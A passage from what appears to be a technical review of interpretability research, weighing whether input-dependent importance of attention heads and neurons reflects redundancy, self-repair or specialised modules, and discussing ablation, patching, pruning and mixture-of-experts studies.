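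### Steady heads are not always the ones to remove

Li and colleagues made part of a model behave the same way for every input, rather than letting a choice vary with the input. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they fixed the attention patterns of the 25% of heads whose patterns varied least, which raised perplexity by only 0.77%.

If steady heads were also unimportant, they would be the best ones to delete. To test this, Li and colleagues intervened after twice as much training as before. They fixed the steady heads in one version, removed them in another, and in a third removed the heads that scored lowest on Michel and colleagues' gradient measure. They then trained each version on the same additional text and compared the results.

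| | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 22.56 | |
| Steadiest 25% of heads: attention fixed | 22.92 | 1.6% |
| Steadiest 25% of heads: removed | 23.02 | 2.0% |
| Lowest-scoring 25% of heads: removed | 22.87 | 1.3% |

The gradient score was therefore a better guide to removal than steadiness. In a parallel comparison with equal training time, the two criteria shared only 19 to 21 of their 36 heads. Random choices would share 9 on average, so steady heads do tend to be less important, but many are not among the least important.

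Model size and timing may affect which intervention works best. In a model with one billion parameters, fixing the steady heads halfway through training raised perplexity by 0.51%, while removing the lowest-scoring heads raised it by 0.67%. This comparison comes from a single training run. Without further training, fixing the attention of 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B lowered average accuracy on five tests by 0.37 points, and accuracy fell further as Li and colleagues fixed more heads.

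The fixed heads were especially useful in a test of memory for pairs of symbols. Li and colleagues trained versions of the small model to recall eight pairs from a text, then tested them on 64 pairs in a text of the same length. The model with fixed heads recalled 54.4% correctly, compared with 29.0% without those heads and 26.2% with ordinary attention. The advantage disappeared when they kept eight pairs and made the text longer. Still, the 64-pair result shows that a head can contribute a lot to an answer while attending to the same positions in every text.

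## Is the variation a sign of redundancy?

Redundancy can explain some of the variation between inputs. The best evidence comes from the copying circuits mentioned earlier, which had different connections but were largely interchangeable. That evidence covers attention heads and MLP blocks, but no published study appears to have run the same test on single neurons, which vary most from prompt to prompt.

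### Two heads that do the same work

Suppose a model's answer margin is the larger of two heads' signals. On input 1, head A's signal is 1.0 and head B's is 0.9. On input 2, head A's signal is 0.9 and head B's is 1.0.

| | Input 1, head A | Input 1, head B | Input 2, head A | Input 2, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
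| Fall in margin when this head goes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fall in margin when both heads go | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ranking flips between the inputs, although the model does the same computation on both. Exact ablation produces the same flip, so a better estimator would not remove it.

Now suppose the heads specialise, so that head A's signal is 1.0 on input 1 and 0 on input 2, and the other head's is the reverse. The gradient scores are the same as before. Only ablation distinguishes the two cases, because removing head A on input 1 now eliminates the whole margin instead of a tenth of it.

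Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found heads like the redundant pair in ten small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some components had large gradients, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single removals predict, but this overstates the interaction because Ye divided the joint drop by the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. The redundancy also varied between models that differed only in their random seed. In one model, removing a single component raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, while removing all of them lowered it by 73 points. In another, the drops were 9 and 14 points.

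Activation patching can reveal redundancy if researchers run it in both directions. Most studies insert a head's output from a contrasting prompt into a run on the original prompt. They could also insert its original output into a run on the contrasting prompt. If both signals are zero on the contrasting prompt, the usual direction gives heads A and B scores of 0.1 and 0 on input 1, while the reverse gives 1.0 and 0.9. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two scores an interaction effect:

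$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{only this head original}} - Y_{\text{only this head replaced}} + Y_{\text{contrasting}}$$

For head A on input 1, that is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. The negative sign means that the rest of the model compensates when the head is removed.

In real models, the two directions can rank heads very differently. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They nearly matched in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.996, on a verb-agreement task where the two prompts differed by one word. But the reverse direction gives scores near zero to heads that matter only when other heads are also active, so it isn't simply better.

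### Self-repair

In the two-head example, removing head A doesn't change head B's signal. In language models, however, later components often change their output after an ablation in ways that offset the damage. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The top token's logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that logit without going through later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

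This model copes with missing parts even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training. An earlier explanation was that models learn to cope because of dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated the test with single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't lower the logit. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction.

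Variation in how much later components compensate for an ablated head can change the head's rank without any change in what the head does. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 on each of two tokens, and when it is ablated, later components restore 0.4 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Its ablation scores are then 0.1 and 0.4.

### Repair without a spare part

Some self-repair has nothing to do with another component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then amplifies whatever remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

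$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems redundant, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the number as a rough guide.

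Erasure is another mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this erasure, and that they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that work in a similar way. In GPT-2 small, two heads that lower the logits of names the model is already about to predict accounted for 39% of the self-repair after researchers removed the three main heads that copy the right name.

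Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from responses that already exist in the intact model. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting those neurons, they moved their activations step by step from the original value ($\lambda = 1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to the value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each of 81 later units (mostly single neurons or directions in a head's output) contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

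$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The contribution of a backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat and then bend. For 68 of the 81 units, the line had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted on three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 units, which contributed more as the main neurons' signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

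This is good evidence against a hidden switch, at least at the one answer position of the tasks tested, but weaker evidence against redundancy. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.6 after a full reversal. Its slope is negative, but it supports the right answer throughout and could partly replace the main neurons.

### Backups that importance scores miss

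GPT-2 small does have backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads, and the answer margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

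Self-repair therefore hides the importance of the backups as well as the main heads, because the backups do little while the main heads are present. Gong and colleagues measured how well different scores identify the backups, using the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give 0.5. Single ablation got 0.60, attribution patching 0.65 and EAP-IG 0.58. Their own score, which measures how much the effect of removing a head grows once the three main heads are gone, got 0.94.

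The backups also seem to be specific to those three heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios for ones at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. When they used 16 of these trios in place of the main heads, the score fell to 0.40. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, the growth score's average correlation with the amount of repair each head did was only 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of the tests.

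Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components have far larger effects than the rest, so partial self-repair rarely hides them. Self-repair matters more for components near the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit, because a difference in repair can move them in or out.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether circuits that look different do different things. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words. It then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. The rule is always the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in natural proportions. They matched word lengths across the bands so that rare words were not also longer.

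For each condition, they drew three new sets of words and searched for a circuit on each set in five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits. The search removes connections between heads and MLP blocks one by one, as long as the model's output hardly changes. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard overlap between two circuits' connections. The last two columns give the accuracy of circuits found on the two rarer bands when run on the two more common ones, and the reverse.

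| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuit on common words | Common-word circuit on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Word frequency had a reliable but tiny effect on which connections the search selected. Repeating the search on the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three searches. Yet circuits worked about as well on the words from another search as on their own, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

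The connections chosen for only one condition were useful in all five, although alone they gave an accuracy of zero. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, accuracy rose by 73.3 points on the other conditions and 75.6 points on the original one. This small difference disappeared when the researchers replaced missing signals with zeros instead of signals from a contrasting prompt.

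On their own, the connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Recovering at least 99%, as mentioned earlier, also required the connections chosen in three or four of the five conditions. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which usually do this kind of copying, were concentrated in the core common to all conditions.

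The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, since those found on common words in Pythia-1.4B got only 71.7% right on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word ones. In a test that didn't depend on the circuits, they inserted the last token's residual stream from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time.

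To check that their method could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a task that needs two different mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether small transformers should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct.

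The main result also held on a second task, where the models chose between "is" and "are". Connections specific to one frequency band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and the connections chosen in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant home advantage, of 1.9 points. The rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and the common-word circuits now transferred better in four of the five models.

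Bayat Makou and colleagues are cautious about their conclusions because they studied only one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. Their search makes a single decision about each connection for the whole prompt, so it would miss frequency bands that use the same connection at different positions. It would also miss differences inside a component. Their positive control was an artificial task in tiny models.

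They also distinguish instability in the search from redundancy in the model. Several small circuits can each be enough without the model having several independent routes to the answer, and only ablating more than one circuit at once would show whether it does. Removing the connections of any one circuit, while leaving all the others in place, reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, which suggests that the model has no complete backup. If it has alternative routes, they probably all run through the same core.

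### Heads that predict one another

We might expect redundant heads to have similar activations, and many heads do. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token to determine how much attention each token gets. It then passes on a mixture of the tokens' value vectors. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear formula can predict a head's keys from those of five other heads, usually in the same layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, the formula explained 76% of the variance on average. In an untrained version, one head's keys explained less than 5% of the variance in another's, so the similarity comes from training.

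Predictable keys do not make heads interchangeable. If one head's keys are exactly the negative of another's, they are perfectly predictable, but with the same queries the heads would attend to opposite tokens. Interchangeable heads would also need to pass on similar information, but in OLMo-2 the heads in a layer read their values from almost entirely separate directions in the residual stream. The prediction also depends on a formula that the researchers fitted afterwards, and nothing in the model applies that formula to replace a missing head.

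Even with the formula, the replacement is imperfect. Storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest halved the memory needed for keys and values, but reduced average accuracy on five tests by 4.5 points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. Reconstructing values did more harm than reconstructing keys. The 24% of variance that the formula misses may also be disproportionately important.

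In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) looked for redundancy in where heads attend. For 500 mathematics problems, he recorded which token each head attended to most at each position, then calculated the information shared by pairs and trios of heads. Every trio had a negative score, which he interprets as redundancy.

The scores may reflect the small sample instead. A head's pattern, the sequence of tokens it attends to, is long enough that every problem can easily produce a different one. If so, any head's pattern identifies the problem, and therefore every other head's pattern, even if the heads have unrelated functions. The pair score is then ln 500, or 6.215, and the trio score is −6.215. BERT's pairs scored almost exactly 6.215. One GPT-2 head had less varied patterns, and pairs containing it scored as low as about 5.4.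 A trio containing that head scored −5.403, as this explanation predicts.

Bouchaffra also pruned GPT-2 using a score based on single heads and pairs of heads. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random heads. The score therefore has some value for pruning, but this doesn't show that the removed heads were redundant, since a head can be dispensable because it does little, even if no other head duplicates its work.

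### Testing for redundancy

Two tests on the model's output would distinguish redundancy from specialisation better than any comparison of activations. Suppose researchers select one set of components using inputs of type 1 and another using inputs of type 2.

| Test | If the sets are redundant | If the sets are specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only set 1 and run type 2 | The model still works | The model fails |
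| Remove set 1 and run type 1 | Little damage | Severe damage |
| Remove both sets and run type 1 | Far more damage than the sum of the separate removals | About the same damage as removing set 1 |

The damage from the joint ablation is better measured by the margin than by the loss. In the earlier two-component example, the extra damage from removing both components came from the curvature of the loss, not from redundancy. Control sets that do similar damage, like those of Gong and colleagues, guard against other side effects of a large ablation.

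Real components will often fall between the two columns. When Lin and colleagues masked retrieval heads, the heads had only partial substitutes, and when Li and Subramani removed the recurring neurons, the remaining ones could not fully replace them. Researchers could test whether the neurons that differ between prompts are interchangeable by keeping only the neurons selected for one addition problem and checking whether the model can still solve another.

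## Is the variation a sign of specialised modules?

The variation in importance is partly a sign of specialisation, but there is much less evidence for modules that work independently. Removing a few heads or neurons can ruin a model's performance on one kind of task while barely affecting its performance on others. But the same models contain heads that are important for nearly every task, and one head can process different information for different tasks.

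### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument that this variation is a sign of specialised modules combines four claims, and each could be false even if the ones above it in the table are true.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Importance varies between inputs | Scores on many inputs | Every input could produce the same ranking |
| The variation is systematic | The same components score high on new inputs of the same kind | Components with nearly equal scores could swap places at random |
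| Components specialise | Removing them damages some tasks much more than others | The variation could follow wording or answer format |
| Specialised components form modules | Each group does its job with little help from other groups | Every task could need a few heads of its own and many that all tasks share |

Rank variance supports only the first claim, because it can be equally high whether a head's rank changes at random, with the answer format, or with the task.

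Low variance in importance rank is not evidence against modules either. Suppose one group of neurons handles grammar, another recalls facts, and processing every input depends on both equally. The model would be modular, but its neurons could keep the same ranks on every input.

### Heads that one skill depends on

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* provides some of the clearest evidence that heads specialise. Its method removes many heads at once and then identifies which of them mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this can take just 100 evaluations, whereas testing the heads one at a time takes 1,024, and choosing five heads by repeating that search after each removal takes 5,120.

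Suppose the full model gets 80% of problems right, removing head A costs 20 points, removing head B costs 15, and no other head matters. Each run leaves out a different random set of heads. If a run leaves out neither A nor B, accuracy stays at 80%, which clears all the missing heads together. Real results are noisier, so the researchers estimate every head's effect from all the runs with a method called Lasso regression:

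$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracy in each of the $M$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head in place, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run *i* leaves out head *j* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $x_j$ is the estimated change in accuracy from removing head *j*. The last term penalises estimates that differ from zero, so most estimates are exactly zero.

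This works if only a few heads matter much and their effects roughly add up. In theory, the number of runs needed then grows with $k\log(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of heads and $k$ is the number that matter. In the experiments, results were more stable when every head was missing from about the same number of runs.

The table shows how many points of accuracy four models lost when the researchers removed the five heads with the most negative estimates for a skill. The number after the slash is the average loss on four general multiple-choice tests.

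| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 / 1.0 | 6.9 / 1.2 | 73.0 / 1.5 | 32.7 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 / 1.0 | 11.7 / 0.7 | 80.0 / 0.5 | 18.3 / 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 / 1.0 | 34.9 / 3.7 | 61.2 / 0.3 | 27.7 / 3.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 / 0.2 | 36.0 / 2.2 | 32.6 / 1.4 | 30.1 / 2.6 |

The damage is highly selective, but some figures are uncertain. For swearing in Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, the standard deviation across three repetitions was 30.2 points. The paper also concludes that skills depend more on a few heads in larger models, but Qwen's mathematics results do not fit this, since the 14-billion-parameter model lost much less than the 7-billion-parameter one.

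Answer format could explain some of the selectivity. The mathematics problems require a written solution, while the general tests only require the model to choose an option, so heads that help it write long answers might look like mathematics heads. But in Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the same five heads also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on an arithmetic test where the model only chooses an answer. Two of the five account for 35 of the 40.6 points lost on the written problems. An earlier study found that one of these two tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The evidence for code is weaker because both code tests require the model to write programs.

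In each of the two smallest Llama models, one head seems to be specialised for a particular test format. Removing it reduced accuracy to about chance on a broad set of exam questions and on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the average on three other tests hardly changed.

The researchers also excluded "universal" heads, which many tasks need, before they measured the damage. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. The small general losses in the table therefore apply only to the remaining heads. When the researchers kept only the heads specific to a task and removed most of the others, the model did poorly even on that task, so these heads are specialised but do not form modules that can do the task alone.

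### Dividing MLP blocks into groups

Researchers have looked for modules among neurons by comparing ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models. In a mixture-of-experts model, an MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tested whether ordinary MLP blocks already contain similar groups. They used T5, an older Google model whose neurons turn negative numbers into zero, and measured how strongly each pair of neurons was active on the same inputs:

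$$\text{co-activation}(u, v) = \sum_x n_u(x)\, n_v(x)$$

They then divided each block into groups of 32 neurons that were often active together and trained a small router to choose groups for each input. The models kept more than 95% of their performance with 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters in use.

That result mostly shows that the model needs few neurons for each input, because random groups worked almost as well. The table gives accuracy in percent for T5-Large with 20% of its neurons in use. The "ideal choice" picks the groups with the highest total activation on each input, which a real system could not identify in advance.

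| | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-active groups, trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random groups, trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-active groups, ideal choice | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random groups, ideal choice | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |

With the trained router, real groups beat random ones by only 1.3 to 4.0 points. The router also used the groups very unevenly. In T5-Small, it chose some groups for more than 80% of film reviews and others for less than 10%.

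Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether such groups have distinct functions in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023). They assembled 576 yes-or-no problems that involved telling apart two senses of a word, recognising true facts or performing a language task. For each problem, they identified the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They called a group functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

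In T5, 33.8% of the groups were functional for word senses, 21.4% for facts and 12.0% for language tasks. Dividing the same neurons into random groups gave 25.2%, 6.1% and 0.7%. Most of the apparent grouping for word senses therefore also appears in random groups. The same neurons can predict many word senses, so a random group that happens to contain a few of them gets a high count. The evidence for grouping is much stronger for facts and tasks.

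Adding noise to about 3% of all the groups lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. At higher levels of disturbance, noise in whole groups did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group work together. But the researchers had picked groups that were useful for four tasks at once, and the damage extended to five other tasks. The experiment therefore identified important groups but did not show that each one serves a particular task. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that different tasks used different groups, but that nearly all of the eight tasks had some groups in common.

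A method for finding groups can also guarantee that they look separate. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module. These modules may be useful summaries, but the method prevents them from overlapping, so their separation isn't evidence that the model itself has separate modules.

### Small groups that pass causal tests

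In a more recent search, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the importance of neurons on single inputs (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). They calculated gradient-times-activation scores for Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and extracted closely linked groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities.

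Each community was tested on new prompts using KL divergence, which is zero if an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from the original ones. A community had to pass three tests within some set of layers. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also had to change it substantially. Keeping the community and removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

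One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing almost all of the other roughly 86,000 MLP neurons in the same six layers produced a median of only 0.053. Six neurons can therefore be enough for this rule, although the test also kept four widely used neurons, every attention head and every other layer.

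Removing any one of the six neurons hardly changed the prediction, because the others could compensate, but removing the two most influential ones together noticeably damaged it. A community that copies words from the prompt lacks this redundancy, and removing a single neuron from it raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A community of neurons could explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may miss other communities, partly because it examines only the last token of each prompt. Most of the communities have narrow functions. In a large sample classified by a language model, 42.3% completed common phrases and only 3.7% handled retrieval or computation. These results support the idea that models contain reusable groups of neurons, but on a much smaller scale than a module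 for mathematics or reasoning.

### The best case for modularity

The best evidence for large modules comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching on pairs of prompts with different correct answers to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons.

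The selected neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same area and 3.0% between tasks in different areas. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four areas. Han and colleagues then replaced the neurons' outputs with those from the contrasting prompts. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons selected for | Other tasks in the same area | Tasks in other areas |
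|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that neurons specialise by area, since the damage carries over to related tasks but mostly not to unrelated ones. It also agrees with the large specificity gaps that Li and Subramani found for neurons. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning.

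The evidence that the areas work independently is weaker. Two random selections of 0.1% of neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%, and even tasks in different areas have about 60 times that overlap. Some of the overlap within areas also comes from very similar tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

Attribution patching also tends to miss neurons that all tasks share. A neuron that helps the model recognise an addition, for example, scores zero if its output is the same for "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The method therefore mainly selects neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and these may be more specialised than the rest of the computation. Han and colleagues did not test whether an area's neurons could do its tasks without the other areas' neurons.

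### How specialised are built-in experts?

Mixture-of-experts models seem the likeliest place to find modules, because their designers divide the neurons into groups before training. But the experts don't correspond neatly to subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored single neurons in six of these models by the size of their contributions:

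$$\text{score}_u = \lVert w^{\text{out}}_u\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(p(t)\, n_u(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert at token *t*, which is zero if the token isn't routed to that expert. Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for conversation, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with 6.25% by chance.

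For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were top neurons for that domain alone, and the router used these experts more for that domain than for others. But such neurons made up only 28% to 40% of the domain's top neurons, and individual experts contained neurons for several domains. This explains why researchers can find that experts are used more for certain subjects without finding an expert for each subject.

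Answer format also affected which neurons ranked highest. For the same kind of content, texts with written answers and texts with multiple-choice questions shared only 35% of their top neurons on average. Two samples with written answers shared 61%, and two multiple-choice samples shared 67%. Comparing written mathematics problems with multiple-choice medical questions would therefore exaggerate specialisation by subject.

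Other studies define specialisation at the level of whole experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) searches for a "standing committee" of experts that are among the most used in over 80% of subject areas. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes the kinds of text the router sends to an expert from the kinds of words the expert promotes. Both matter because an expert might receive mostly medical text but only help with grammar.

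### The best case for shared machinery

Two tasks that look unrelated can use most of the same heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One uses sentences like the one about John and Mary. The other lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. They worked backwards from the logits and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage.

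The two circuits contained 32 different heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of similar size from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads. In both tasks, some of the shared heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. For the sentences about names, the model also uses three inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a fourth head that lowers that name's logit directly. For the coloured objects, three different heads pass on information about which object the question concerns.

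The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Replacing their outputs slightly improved the answer margin. Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the head that lowers logits to attend only to the two wrong colours in each question. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%.

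The researchers had to know the right answer to make this change, so the higher accuracy is not surprising. The change in the copying heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the other task. The inhibition heads had kept the same role, although they had gone from essential to slightly harmful.

Both tasks require copying a word from the prompt, which makes shared heads more likely. But in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing years shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore treats shared circuits as possible in other tasks but says they shouldn't be assumed.

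These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who studied only neurons, because specialised neurons could work out the content of an answer while shared heads move it to the right place. The overlaps that Li and Subramani found between tasks are consistent with this explanation, but a comparison that left out MLP blocks would test it better.

### The same heads with different facts

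Even if two tasks use the same heads, the heads may process different information in each task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing the question while keeping the facts in the prompt fixed. Each prompt states whether there are connections from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The question is either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether there is a direct connection from A to C.

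They measured the influence of one site in the model on a later one, and the importance of each site for the answer:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replaced}}$$

To measure influence, they shifted the output of head *i* by $\delta$ = 2 standard deviations in each direction and recorded the resulting values at site *j*, $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$. They measured importance as the fall in the answer margin $m$ when they mean-ablated site *i*. They did this for three heads and one later point in the residual stream, which gave six influence values and four importance values per question.

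To compare the questions, they treated each set of values as a vector and measured the angle between the two. The angle depends only on the relative sizes of the values. If the importance of two heads changes from (1, 2) to (2, 4), the angle is zero, but if it changes to (2, 1), the angle is 37°.

Influence changed more than importance in every model when all four sites were included. The table lists this difference and then the separate angles for the three heads alone.

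| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The first column provides little information about heads because the point in the residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors. Their direction can barely change even if the heads' importance does. When only the heads were included, no model showed a reliable difference between the two angles.

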